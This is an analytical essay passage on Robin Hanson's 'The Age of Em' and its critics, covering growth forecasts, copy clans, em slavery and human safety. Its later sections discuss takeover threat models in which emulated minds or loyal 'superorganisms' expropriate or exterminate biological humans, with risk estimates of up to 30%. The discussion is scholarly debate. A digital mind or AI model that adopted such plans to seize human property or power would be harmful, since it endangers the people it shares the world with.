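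Hanson's estimate also covers only the machines inside a factory. A growing economy needs more buildings, mines, power stations and chip plants. Denain and Rivière (2026) found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and at least two years in most Western countries. Among their wartime examples, output grew fastest in American synthetic rubber, a single industry that the government was directing money into. It rose 4.65-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months.

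Denain and Rivière also looked for parts that would run short if demand for robots suddenly jumped. The scarcest were precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025. Denain and Rivière assumed ordinary human engineers and factory workers, so their figures can't refute a forecast about ems. But the figures suggest that doubling in months would already match the best wartime efforts, and that doubling in weeks would require something new.

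In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson made the smaller claim that making and retiring machine workers as needed "could easily double or quadruple growth rates", which would cut a 15-year doubling time to between four and eight years. He attributed the rest of the acceleration to falling computer prices and to faster innovation as more people used and studied computers.

### Two million years of doubling times

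Hanson also argues from history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits a curve to estimates of world output over two million years, treating history as a series of eras, each with its own steady doubling time. In his preferred version, a new era can replace the old one or build on it. Farming mostly replaced hunting, because both needed the same land and labour, while industry built on farming and so took over more gradually.

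| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140-fold |
| Next era, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140- to 250-fold |

A simpler version, which adds the eras together, gives much less precise results. Its doubling time for industry is 15 years, and its forecasts for the next era's doubling time are 0.05 years (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 and 4 years. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson used speed-ups of 60-fold and 250-fold and wrote that the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

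This record contains only two jumps between human economies. Hanson adds a third, from brain growth to hunting, though he concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable with output. Most of the output figures are also derived from population, because the economic historian Brad De Long, who produced them, assumed that people lived near subsistence for most of history and that output therefore rose and fell with population. A participant in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, an online discussion of such extrapolations, remarked that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to a verbal debate.

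Hanson tested his curves by refitting them to data only up to 1900. The simple version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold.

Hanson's preferred version has also done badly since he published it. It implied that industry would fully take over in 2020, when output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years and speeding up. According to Open Philanthropy, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post, lists each doubling since the year 0. The fastest on its list took 15 years and ended in 1975, and later ones have been slower. The economy hasn't reached the 6.3-year doubling time from which Hanson forecast doublings every one to two weeks.

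Open Philanthropy also explains the longer record without separate eras, saying that growth has tended to speed up as the economy has got bigger. A formula for growth of that kind gives infinite output on a particular date, which can't happen, so it doesn't provide a believable doubling time for the next era. Hanson tried a curve like this and found that its average error was 10%, against less than 2% for his own, and that it reached infinity in 2004. Both readings allow for another great acceleration, but only Hanson's gives a figure for it, and that figure is based on very few cases.

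### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, thinks the evidence comes nowhere near supporting the forecast of monthly doubling. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on Bet On It, he wrote that the world economy "will never double in size annually, much less monthly", because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. In a written exchange with Hanson, he argued that zoning rules alone could be enough to slow growth, and that natural resources and good locations would run short. He also thinks that nearly all fantastic claims are false, so this one starts with a tiny probability that a couple of weak arguments can't raise much. Caplan could accept a 1% chance that ems will appear within a century. If they do, he thinks one in a million is a "generous" estimate of the chance that the economy will start doubling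 every month.

Hanson replied that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles. He agreed that regulation and other delays would hold the em economy back at first, but said his book is mainly about what happens afterwards. The first city or nation to remove the obstacles might quickly dominate the world, which gives somebody a strong motive to try. Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, because bigger and faster changes meet more of them.

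Caplan has the stronger argument on this last point. Monthly doubling would multiply the economy about 4,000-fold in a year, and the economy would run into shortages that no society has faced. But one in a million is far too confident. Growth has jumped by a factor of 60 or more at least twice, and the people living before each jump had no reason to expect it.

Caplan also guessed that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him. The closest evidence is a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Asked about a scenario of rapid AI progress, which they gave a 14% chance, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% overall. That is far slower than monthly doubling. However, Hanson's forecast depends on machines that can do every job, and the survey's scenario stops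 short of that.

### What copyable labour does in growth models

Economists who model that condition find much faster growth. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what it would take for world output to grow by 30% a year, or double about every 2.6 years. In their basic model, investors can add machine workers and other capital, but technology doesn't improve. Output grows by 30% a year if a machine worker costs $15,000 to build and the economy saves a fifth of its output. With the same formula and savings rate, a worker would have to cost about $130 for output to double every month. Computer prices would have to halve about seven times to reach that level, which is possible within a few decades at recent rates.

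Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens when the extra workers do research. New ideas raise output, which pays for more workers, who find more ideas, but ideas also get harder to find, which slows this. Using estimates of how quickly ideas have become harder to find in the American economy, they calculate that growth keeps accelerating as long as 1% more workers and capital gives at least 0.68% more output. Many economists think the figure is close to 1%. An economy that began by growing 30% a year could therefore speed up, which helps Hanson's case.

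Hanson's model of machine intelligence, however, gives a much lower growth rate than his book. Erdil and Besiroglu report that in the 2001 version, with conservative numbers, annual growth rises from 4.3% to about 40%, so the economy doubles roughly every two years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Growth economists disagree mainly about weak links, the tasks that hold up everything else when they lag behind. If nine of the ten steps in building a house become instant, building it still takes as long as the tenth step. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this idea to American economic history. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists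 and AI optimists talk past each other*, the figures from that model imply that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects the last tasks to be automated sooner than in Jones's scenarios, so it forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Even the fastest scenario Jones considers reaches only 13% by then.

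Much of this dispute would not apply to ems with good bodies, because they could do every task that biological humans can. Land, energy, slow chemical processes or the law could still limit growth, but a shortage of workers could not. One reader of Overcoming Bias imagined a factory that can clone itself whenever a human pushes a button. The number of humans available to push buttons would eventually limit its growth, though they do almost none of the work. Planning permission could have the same effect. If a human council takes three months to approve a building, an economy that could double every month has to wait. Zoning is therefore a stronger example than Caplan may have realised, at least wherever humans still make the rules.

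Recent work on AI raises similar issues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the growth of factories and infrastructure separately from growth in measured output, and predicts a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that full automation could make AI research ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared, but this estimate covers progress in AI, not the output of the whole economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers possible obstacles, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments.

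*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closest to Hanson's reasoning. In its model, reducing the hardware each AI researcher needs has the same effect as population growth, because the same hardware can run more of them. Without these efficiency gains, the number of researchers stays fixed and progress can't keep growing exponentially. Hanson likewise expects growth to come mainly from adding workers, and innovation to matter less to ems than it does to us.

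Together, these models make growth of tens of per cent a year quite plausible once workers can be copied. Monthly doubling also requires assuming cheap hardware, high savings and no slow steps anywhere in the economy.

### A year or two by the calendar

Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two because past eras each lasted a similar number of doublings. In his 2008 count, the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era, and ten times so far in the industrial era. Animal brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared. If the em economy doubles every month, 10 to 16 doublings would take 10 to 16 months.

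Hanson doesn't know why the number of doublings should be similar, and the similarity may be a coincidence. Physical limits give a better reason to expect a short era. Two years of monthly doubling would make the economy about 16 million times larger. If energy use grew as fast as output, then after about 13 doublings it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

To a kilo-em, the same period would last one or two thousand subjective years and feel rather uneventful. An economy that doubles every calendar month would take 83 subjective years to double, much slower than ours. Hanson expects slower ems' jobs to change before their careers end, while kilo-ems could finish a career in much the same world they started it in.

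The era would last much longer if growth were slower than Hanson forecasts. If the economy doubled every two years, as in his own growth model, 10 to 16 doublings would take 20 to 32 calendar years. That would give governments time to change their laws and people time to move their savings, while the kilo-ems would live through at least 20,000 years of their own history.

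## How would emulated workers organise their work, firms and laws?

If the em era felt like a thousand years or more to its inhabitants, firms and cities would have plenty of time to try different ways of running themselves. Hanson expects ems to end up with the most efficient arrangements in business, law and government, because stronger competition gets rid of wasteful practices faster. He expects competition to be stronger partly because ems would be poor. He writes in the book's *Introduction* that our increased wealth "buffers us more from our mistakes", and ems near subsistence would have very little such protection. Success would also spread quickly, because anyone could copy a good worker or a whole good team.

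Under this rule, firms would be bigger than today's, with lower profit margins and less varied products. Hostile takeovers would be more common, since an investor would make money by buying a badly run firm and fixing it.

### Copies of a thousand people

Most ems would be copies of very few people. An employer who needs a thousand programmers today can give only one of the jobs to the best programmer, so 999 less able people fill the rest. An employer of ems could fill all thousand with copies of the best one. In a comment on Bayesian Investor's review, Hanson guessed that typical pay would be about 10% above subsistence. If an em cost $15,000 a year to run, typical pay would then be $16,500. An em who did 15% less work would earn about $14,000, which wouldn't cover her running costs.

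Hanson writes in the book that most ems would descend from "the thousand humans best suited for em jobs". Reason's reviewer took this to mean that only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, would ever be scanned. On the book's website, Hanson makes the weaker claim that the thousand most productive copy clans would earn most of the wages. Other people could be scanned, but their copies would find little work, partly because members of the big clans would prefer to deal with people they already know. A thousand is a round number, and little else in the scenario would change if it were 300 or 5,000. If there were a trillion ems, the average clan in the top thousand could have nearly a billion members.

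Pay would become much more equal between jobs. Once a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a janitor, both would cost about the same to employ, so Hanson expects the em economy to use more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours.

He also expects ems to have the traits that go with productivity today. They would be clever, conscientious and agreeable, and more likely than we are to be married, religious and early risers. Some of these predictions are shakier than others. For example, early risers may do well now because offices open in the morning, which wouldn't matter to an em whose employer can start its working day at any time.

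### What clans do

Hanson expects members of a clan to trust each other more than identical twins do, since they share memories as well as genes. So he expects clans to do many things that individuals and families do now. A clan would borrow and invest for its members, buy goods for them, negotiate their pay and represent them in politics. It might also buy a large stake in a firm where many of its members work, which would give the firm less reason to worry that they would cheat it.

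Clan members could also learn from each other's lives. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander imagines a copy of Elon Musk meeting a copy of Taylor Swift in a bar. The Musk copy finds from the records that Swifts say yes to Musks 87.35% of the time. Once the two are dating, each clan's council tells its member which problems usually come up and what has worked before.

Clans would be legally liable for what their members do, because an em who expects to end the same day has little to fear from prison, and a poor one can't pay damages. A court can fine the clan, which has savings and needs a good name to get work, so the clan has a strong motive to control its members.

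Hanson doesn't think clans would be an unmixed blessing. If the judge, the auditor and the accused manager are all copies of John, nobody outside the clan will trust the verdict. Hanson thinks ems would need strict rules against nepotism, and that they would rely less on expert opinion because of it. Shifting coalitions of clans might also dominate the politics of firms and cities, at a high cost in lobbying. (The next section considers whether a clan could act as one agent.)

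### Spurs, and the em who is always on holiday

Hanson expects that at any one time most ems would be spurs, copies made for a short task. When the task is done, the spur ends or retires to a much slower speed. He cites research that people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance for each minute they work and recover about 1% for each minute they rest. After an hour, a worker has lost about 6% and needs a six-minute break. An employer who replaces the worker with a fresh copy doesn't need to pay for the break, or for sleep, weekends and retirement. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer loses whatever the spur learned from the task.

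In an extreme version that Alexander works out, a "trunk" em goes on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes 1,000 copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them, so about 99.9% of the ems running at any moment are working. If an em costs $15,000 a year to run, the trunk's endless holiday adds $15 a year to the cost of each job. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, so it starts work in a good mood.

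The arithmetic is right, but few jobs would suit the arrangement. A copy would be exhausted long before the 24 hours were up, though the employer could fix that by making fresh copies every hour or two. The bigger problem is that the trunk never works, so it never gets better at the job, and each copy's experience disappears at the end of the day. Alexander's example of a similar scheme is a surgeon who does five operations a day and has nothing to carry over to the next. Hanson told a commenter on Econlib that in many jobs workers learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. An employer could keep some of this knowledge by making an experienced copy the next trunk.

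An em in this scheme who judged its odds by counting copies would wake up expecting a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of working all day and then ending. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as a choice about what to remember, and to worry about it much less than we worry about death. Selection would produce this attitude even if it were mistaken, because employers would copy the people who didn't mind.

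Spurs could also check secrets without spreading them. A police spur could read a suspect's private files and then end, reporting nothing unless it found a crime. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed space that lets out only a yes or no. An em who wants to convince another without revealing a secret can put a spur of each inside, where its spur explains everything to the other's. The other em learns only whether it would have agreed.

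### Markets, auctions and votes

Hanson thinks ems may use prediction markets to make decisions. Traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests that the event is about 70% likely. A firm considering whether to replace its chief executive could open two markets in its own future share price. The exchange would cancel trades in the first market if she leaves and trades in the second if she stays. The firm would then pick the option with the higher price. Hanson calls this a decision market, and thinks competitive clans and cities might commit to governing this way. Ems would have a special reason to do so, because a trader whose bets are biased towards his own clan loses money, while a biased expert may not.

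Hanson suggests using auctions to divide up space in cities. Suppose two floors of a building are for sale, and a firm would pay $100 for both but only $10 for either alone. Two other buyers would each pay $40 for one floor. The firm should get both, since $100 is more than the $80 the other buyers would pay in total. But if the owner sells the floors separately, the firm has to bid more than $40 for the first, and wastes most of that if it then loses the second. In a combinatorial auction, it can bid $100 for the pair without bidding on either floor alone.

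Hanson thinks such auctions could replace central zoning, and also allocate power and cooling. This matters to his growth forecast because Caplan said that zoning alone could stop the economy from doubling every month. The auctions would be difficult because the number of possible packages rises very fast. Twenty floors can be combined in more than a million ways, and a city would have many thousands of floors.

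Voting is harder, because anyone with money could make voters. For what it costs to run one kilo-em, a clan could run a million copies at a thousandth of human speed, and get a million votes if each em had one. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. The kilo-em would then have 1,000 votes, the same as the million slow copies combined. This removes the reason to create voters, but the most votes would go to whoever spends most on hardware, and officials would have to monitor everyone's speed intrusively to prevent cheating. Bayesian Investor thought it odd that the book gives the future of democracy less than twice as much space as the future of swearing.

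Ems would fear mind theft more than being ended. A thief who copies an em gets a trained worker without paying for the training, and can torture the copy for its secrets or enslave it. Hanson expects ems to protect themselves with operating systems that have provably secure cores, and with software that gives each part of a system only the powers it needs. Ems would also travel carefully, since most long trips would mean sending a copy of the mind over a network. An em in an odd situation would suspect it was in a simulation, perhaps one set up to test its loyalty or extract its secrets. Hanson thinks this suspicion would make ems behave especially reliably in such situations.

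### A forecast or a manifesto?

Alexander noticed that efficient institutions in the em world are often ones Hanson already favours. He credits Hanson with inventing prediction markets and notes that Hanson has pushed them for decades, with varying success. He calls the book partly "a manifesto" that lets Hanson explain his favourite ideas to thousands of people who think they are reading fun science fiction.

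As a warning, Alexander cited John Watkins's forecast that English would drop its inefficient letters. The letters remain because nobody gains by dropping them alone. Someone who stops using C just looks as if he can't spell, even if everyone might gain by stopping together. Competition works well when a firm gains from a change it can make by itself. Using spurs and copying the best programmer are changes of this kind, because the first employer to do either would undercut its rivals. City auctions are different because a whole city has to adopt them, although competition between cities might eventually have the same effect.

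Decision markets are the most awkward case for Hanson because firms could adopt them now, and companies already compete hard, but very few have. Perhaps managers resist them because a market would expose bad decisions, in which case harder competition would remove those managers. Or the markets may work less well than Hanson thinks. He says only that ems "may" use them, but in *My Questions For Bryan*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he asked critics to judge his forecasts by how well they follow from widely accepted academic theory. It follows from accepted theory that a firm will copy its best worker, but not that a city will govern itself through a betting market.

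### Would most ems be slaves?

Caplan thinks competition would have a much worse result. In his first critique of the book, he asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a later post, he argued that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves". He said that most people would feel no more sympathy for ems than for animals, so the law wouldn't protect them, and that humans would decide which brains to copy and would choose docile ones.

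Caplan thinks the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know what each one can do. An owner who threatened to execute everybody below the 90th percentile would have to kill 90% of his workforce. An owner of ems could give a few dozen copies of a worker life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they achieved, and threaten all the other copies with pain if they did worse. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this an excellent future for humans.

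Hanson replied that at subsistence wages, owning a worker would bring hardly any profit. An em who costs $15,000 a year to run and earns 10% more would bring an owner at most $1,500 a year, before paying for guarding and monitoring. In Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than they would earn as free workers, because a worker who can threaten to quit gets a much bigger share of the income. That is true of someone who earns several times what it costs to live, but an owner can take little from a worker whose pay barely covers survival. The economist Evsey Domar used the same reasoning to explain why serfdom appeared where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, since landlords there would otherwise have had to pay high wages.

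The strength of this reply depends on how low wages fall. On his website, Hanson says almost all wages would be within "roughly a factor of four" of the cost of hardware and utilities. If those cost $15,000 a year, an em who earned four times that would bring an owner up to $45,000 a year, though some of the money would go to rest and training, which a slave would also need.

Hanson dealt with slavery briefly in the hardback. According to Alexander, he wrote that it would probably be rare because ems would have a strong rule of law, slaves are less productive than free workers, and owners would gain little. After Caplan's criticism, Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and published the results in July 2016 as *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias. The 2018 paperback adds a section called Slavery.

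In the 2016 post, Hanson found that slave owners relied on pain and close control mainly for simple physical work such as rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. They treated domestic servants and craftsmen better and often let them keep some of what they earned, because such work depends on care and initiative, and because these slaves had more chances to escape or do damage. Some slaves eventually bought their freedom. Most em jobs would be complex, so Hanson concluded that full control would be profitable in only a few. For the rest, he thought it would be enough for the em to owe its creator money.

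In the blog post *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) called the review "a bit too quick" and said some of its statements were simply wrong. The first one he disputed was that slaves made up about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves in the slave states, about a third of the population.

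Even a correct figure wouldn't tell us much about ems. Hanson's review shows that slavery was limited partly because slaves were hard to get. Most were captured in war, and for most of history interest rates were too high for owners to profit from raising slaves from childhood. Copying removes both limits. Hanson concedes that a single enslaved em could supply a whole industry if the law allowed it. He also points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or murder victims. That is a good reason to expect that ems would start out free, but it wouldn't protect an em whose mind somebody stole fifty subjective years later.

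Caplan's best example of terror applied to difficult work is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists built a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed. But they also had an American design from spies, and some of them wanted their country to have the bomb. When Hanson asked who thinks torture would make the world's few hundred most productive people more productive in the long run, Caplan answered that he did, if they weren't free to quit. The Soviet case doesn't support his claim, because it is a single case with other explanations, and slave owners who wanted skilled work mostly turned to rewards.

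The evidence for docility is weaker still. Caplan compared ems with the rebellious American slaves whose owners sent them to "breakers" to be made obedient. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson answered that docility would be worth so much only if rebellion were frequent and expensive, in which case slaves would be bad business compared with free workers. He also found that studies of personality group docility with passivity, which goes with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he added that breaks and wandering minds help people work well, so thoughtless workers would lose to thoughtful ones. (A later section deals with drugs and mind tweaks.)

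Much of the book depends on whether ems would behave like humans or like robots. Caplan checked five random pages and judged 80% of the claims on them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reviewed Caplan's list and counted real disagreements on 12 of 19 claims, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. Without those six, Caplan would have disputed about 31% of the claims.

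The history of coerced labour supports Hanson on skilled, open-ended work, but it is less reassuring about spurs, which he expects to do most of the work. A spur's task may last an hour, and thousands of copies may do the same one, so an owner would know exactly how much each copy can do. Caplan says terror is profitable under those conditions. But an employer could instead copy someone who has just come back from holiday and is happy to do the task for just the cost of the hardware. Torturing a reluctant worker would save money only if fear made people work better than enthusiasm does.

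Debt may be a bigger danger to ems than violence. Hanson notes that about 0.3% of people today are slaves, mostly through debt bondage, and many ems would begin life owing the price of their own hardware and training. He says that the harder it is for workers to change jobs, the closer they are to slavery. An em who can take its debt to another employer is a poor worker with a loan, but if the lender also controls the only computer the em can run on, the em can't leave, whatever the contract says.

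## Would biological humans be safe among emulated minds?

Biological humans would own almost everything when ems arrive, and Hanson expects this ownership to protect them. People would lose their jobs but keep their shares, houses and land, and live on the income while ems did the work. They would then be roughly like pensioners today, who rely on younger people to keep honouring claims built up earlier.

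### Retiring all at once

In a talk about the book, Hanson said that all humans would have to retire at once, because wages would fall well below what a human needs to live on. People could afford this if their investments kept up with the economy. If the economy doubled every month for two years and investments grew at the same rate, savings would double 24 times, multiplying by about 16.8 million. The table compares that with slower growth, including the two-year doubling time from Hanson's growth model.

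| Time for savings to double | $10,000 after one year | $10,000 after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $41 million | $168 billion |
| Two months | $640,000 | $41 million |
| Two years | $14,000 | $20,000 |

Someone whose savings had grown to $168 billion couldn't buy 16.8 million times as much of everything, because other people's savings would have grown too. She would own the same share of the world as before, and although there would be far more computers, the amount of coastline wouldn't have changed. Even so, humans would be very rich by the ems' standards. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander imagines them as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" who spend enough on a cheeseburger to keep thousands of ems in luxury for life.

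Not all savings would grow this fast. A $10,000 government bond paying a fixed 4% would be worth about $10,800 after two years. Someone who bought shares six months late would end up with a sixty-fourth as much as someone who bought at the start. If human investments doubled every two months while the economy doubled every month, their owners would be 4,096 times richer after two years, but their share of the world's wealth would have shrunk by the same factor.

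Many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson said in the talk that these people would run out of money and starve unless they had arranged insurance or some way of sharing beforehand, and he recommended that they do so. He said that some places have looked after such people in the past and others haven't, and that the future would probably vary in the same way.

His 1994 advice, to own shares and property and to sell a fraction of one's future wages, suits a well-paid programmer better than someone whose pay barely covers the rent. Selling future wages would also bring in little once investors expected ems to drive those wages down.

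Providing for everyone would be cheap if people invested early. A fund that put $100 into em-economy shares for each person on Earth would cost about $800 billion, less than 1% of a year's world output. After twelve monthly doublings, each person's share would be worth about $410,000. The years before growth takes off are probably more dangerous. Hanson expects the transition from today's growth to monthly doubling to take perhaps ten years or less, and wages in some trades could collapse during that time while investments were still growing at ordinary rates.

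### What the book leaves out

Caplan complained on Econlib that *The Age of Em* has "vanishingly little" to say about the lives of biological humans. He later estimated that they get about 2% of the book, and argued on Bet On It that an author who was really neutral about whether ems are conscious would have given humans about half. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so for him the humans matter most.

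Hanson replied to Caplan in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that giving biological humans equal space would have made the book very short, because "very little happens to biological humans during the em era". Caplan's rejoinder called this bizarre, since the whole species would become fabulously rich and stop working almost overnight. He asked how happy people would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of religion and party politics.

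Hanson's answer is reasonable if everything goes well, because two years isn't long for a retired person. But his argument that humans would be safe depends on what they do in those two years. They could elect governments that ban ems, or sell their shares in a panic. They could also let their poorer neighbours starve, and the survivors might then have more to fear from each other than from ems. Hanson leaves this gap partly because he was describing what happens if nobody intervenes. The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) quotes him calling this a "no-action baseline" and admitting that the book only begins a policy analysis.

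The two economists also disagreed about the word "marginalized", which Hanson uses for humans in the em era. Caplan pointed out that nobody feels sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars. Hanson explained that he had borrowed the word from people at his talks, who minded losing their central place even after they understood that humans could own most of the em world "for a while". How long humans kept that ownership would depend on the ems.

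### Why ems might respect human property

Younger people could kill today's retirees and take their savings. Hanson says they don't because such an attack would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on, and because many people have close ties to someone who is retired. He hopes ems would treat humans the same way, provided both use the same courts, banks and markets.

Some ems would have savings, and many more would belong to clans that own shares and lend money. If a court let ems seize a human's shares because the owner was slow and useless, somebody could use the same ruling against an em. Retired ems would be most at risk, since they would be slow and living on their savings. Alexander thinks they might become a powerful lobby for slow rich people, both human and em, much as organised pensioners are a powerful lobby in American politics.

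Hanson had already made a version of this argument in 1994. He compared uploads refusing to repay their loans and taking everything by force to our children refusing to repay student loans or pay for Social Security, and to short people rising up tonight to kill all the tall people. Short people don't do this, he wrote, because they know that blond people might be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and their owners.

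He concluded that ems should live and work among ordinary people and use the same institutions for lending and trading. He thought it would be unwise to confine them to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily, or make them property. He also argued against delaying the technology, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held up the scanning of brains. The transition would then be more sudden, and copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost all the jobs. In the talk, he added that ems who had succeeded despite human opposition might resent it later, when humans needed their goodwill.

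This advice is hard to follow. Humans would have to welcome ems as equals while ems took their jobs. If Caplan is right that the law wouldn't protect ems, they would begin as property, one of the conditions Hanson linked to revolt. Hanson also didn't say how high his proposed tax on ems could go before it became one of the heavy taxes he warned against.

A bigger problem with the analogy is that short and tall people live together, while most ems and humans wouldn't. Hanson predicts that ems will crowd into a few dense cities and leave most of the Earth to humans. A kilo-em talking to a human would experience a one-second pause as nearly 17 minutes, so few kilo-ems would have a human among their best friends. Hanson expects ems whose work involves humans to run at human speed, and these could maintain some ties. But for most ems, the separation he warned against would happen without anyone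 ordering it. He thinks they would feel some nostalgia and gratitude towards humans, as we do towards our ancestors, but not much respect.

Ems could also harm humans without stealing anything. Hanson pointed out in the talk that humans would probably die if they destroyed nature, but ems, which are made in factories, would not, so they would be less eager to protect it. For example, if energy use grew as fast as output, then after seven monthly doublings, waste heat would add about 5 watts to every square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the roughly 4 watts trapped by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. To keep humans safe, ems would therefore have to limit pollution as well as respect ownership, and they would bear most of the cost of those limits.

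### A small risk, repeated

Caplan's strongest objection is that many generations of ems would pass in one human year, so even if each had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance for the year would be around 40%.

The arithmetic works if about 100 generations fit into a year, which for kilo-ems means generations of ten subjective years. With generations of 30 years, the chance falls to about 15%, and with generations as long as the century-long careers Hanson mentions in the talk, it falls to about 5%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the risk needn't stay constant. A legal system that had lasted 500 years might be harder to overturn than a new one. Caplan expects the opposite, because within a few generations ems would have their own identity and social networks, and would share a planet with a small group of idle people who owned most of it.

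How much of the world's wealth humans own affects their safety. If humans keep most of it, ems have much to gain by taking it. If the human share shrinks to a few thousandths of a per cent, ems have less to gain, but humans also have less to offer any em who might defend them.

Hanson replied that Caplan had read too much reassurance into the book, and that offering a "reasonable hope" that humans would survive was different from telling them not to worry. Caplan answered that this didn't show what was wrong with his calculation. The two met again in October 2016 to debate at the Soho Forum in New York. Caplan reported in Econlib (2016) that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation at 30%. In a comment under the post, Hanson wrote that he had meant at most 30%, but wasn't sure what he had said.

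Even as an upper limit, 30% is high for a scenario in which nobody takes over the world. Caplan is less worried than his calculation would justify, because he expects humans to copy only docile, robot-like people. He thinks human-like ems would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met, but that employers wouldn't make many of them.

### Copies who would die for each other

Even if short people wanted to revolt, they would struggle to organise, since any of them might warn a tall friend and few would want to die for the cause. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes ems who would have neither problem. They belong to superorganisms, which are groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

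Shulman thinks some people already have suitable values. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life and commitments. Others might agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological connection to a future person, in which case a copy can stand in for the original. Shulman cites a survey in which just over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds a functional duplicate elsewhere.

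To produce a loyal group, or superorganism, its organisers would test copies of a candidate thoroughly, including in staged situations, inspect the software, and save the state that passed. Each copy made from that state would work for a short time and agree to be deleted before its experiences could change its values, and a fresh copy would replace it. This would also make the group more productive, because it could always run copies at their best and discard failed experiments in training. When wages are near subsistence, even a modest advantage lets a group outbid its rivals for hardware, so Shulman expects superorganisms to make up most of the em population in an unregulated market.

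Shulman gives an example of how this would affect war. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but the retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's people. Nobody who cares mainly about himself would strike, since he would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism that struck would lose 90% of its copies, then replace them on hardware built with the spoils of war. Shulman regards this loss as no worse for its members than the ordinary deletion they accept every day.

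Much of what keeps short people peaceful wouldn't stop a superorganism from attacking humans. It could plan an attack with little fear of informers, because it has tested every member's loyalty, and casualties wouldn't deter it. It might not have retirees, since copies that end after a short period of work don't need savings. The group would still own property, and it might fear that other groups would attack it next. But a few hundred clans could bargain over who gets what after the humans are gone, which billions of strangers couldn't.

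In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that groups with strongly shared values tend to be small. A brain is better integrated than a species, and a firm is better integrated than a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, so their values diverge, and the differences may be expensive to detect and remove. A group that kept reverting to one saved copy would also learn less. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains at lower cost. For example, an em could agree before it was copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Hanson concluded that Shulman had shown, at most, that em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours.

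This is a good reply to the idea that one superorganism would run the world, but it is weaker support for the claim that humans would be safe. Attackers wouldn't need to agree about everything to rob people who think a thousand times more slowly than they do. A few large clans might be enough if they were strong in the cities that held human-owned assets and the other clans didn't intervene. Whether the others intervened would depend on how much they valued the courts, so Hanson's original argument still partly applies. But it now has to hold among a small number of powerful groups, and the comparison with short people is not very informative about such groups.

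### What comes after the ems

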